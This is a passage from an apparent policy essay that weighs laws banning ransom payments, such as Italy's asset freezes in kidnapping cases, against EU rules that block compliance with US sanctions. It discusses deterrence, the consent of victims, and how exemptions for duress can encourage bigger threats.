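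His claim about longer captivity is only partly right. Barbieri and Mete found that kidnappings across Italy lasted 99 days on average in the 1980s and 74 in the 1990s, although some of the later Sardinian ones were very long. But his main objection doesn't depend on the average. A family that can't pay because of the freeze suffers in order to deter kidnappers who might have taken someone else, and it never agreed to do so. Detotto and colleagues cite a similar argument by Block and Tinsley, who accept that paying may harm others but find it hard to justify a law that punishes the victim instead of the criminal. James Neilson, the executive quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, made the same complaint about Britain's plan, saying that desperate victims would become criminals if they paid and could face long disruption if they didn't.

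Defenders reply that the law should protect future victims as well as present ones. If Brandt and Sandler's earlier estimate is right, saving one hostage with a concession leads to the abduction of two or three more people, who didn't consent either. If everyone expects the law to work, kidnappers might also leave the first family alone. This reply is strong when kidnappers choose victims who can pay, but weak when the ban doesn't change whom they attack. It also doesn't justify leaving families uncompensated when the public benefits from their refusal.

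Legislators have softened some of these laws. Italy exempted close relatives from punishment, but not go-betweens or people who bought insurance. The EU lets firms apply for permission to comply with American sanctions if refusing would seriously damage their interests or the EU's. In the Bank Melli case, the Court of Justice ruled that before annulling a firm's cancellation of a contract, a national court must consider whether doing so would cause the firm disproportionate economic loss and whether the firm had applied for this permission.

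Exemptions for duress can encourage threateners to make larger threats. If a court excuses firms that would lose half their business but not firms that would lose a tenth, a foreign government that wants them to comply has a reason to threaten half their business. Italy's exemption for relatives avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how bad the threat is, but kidnappers can still deal with the people most willing to pay.
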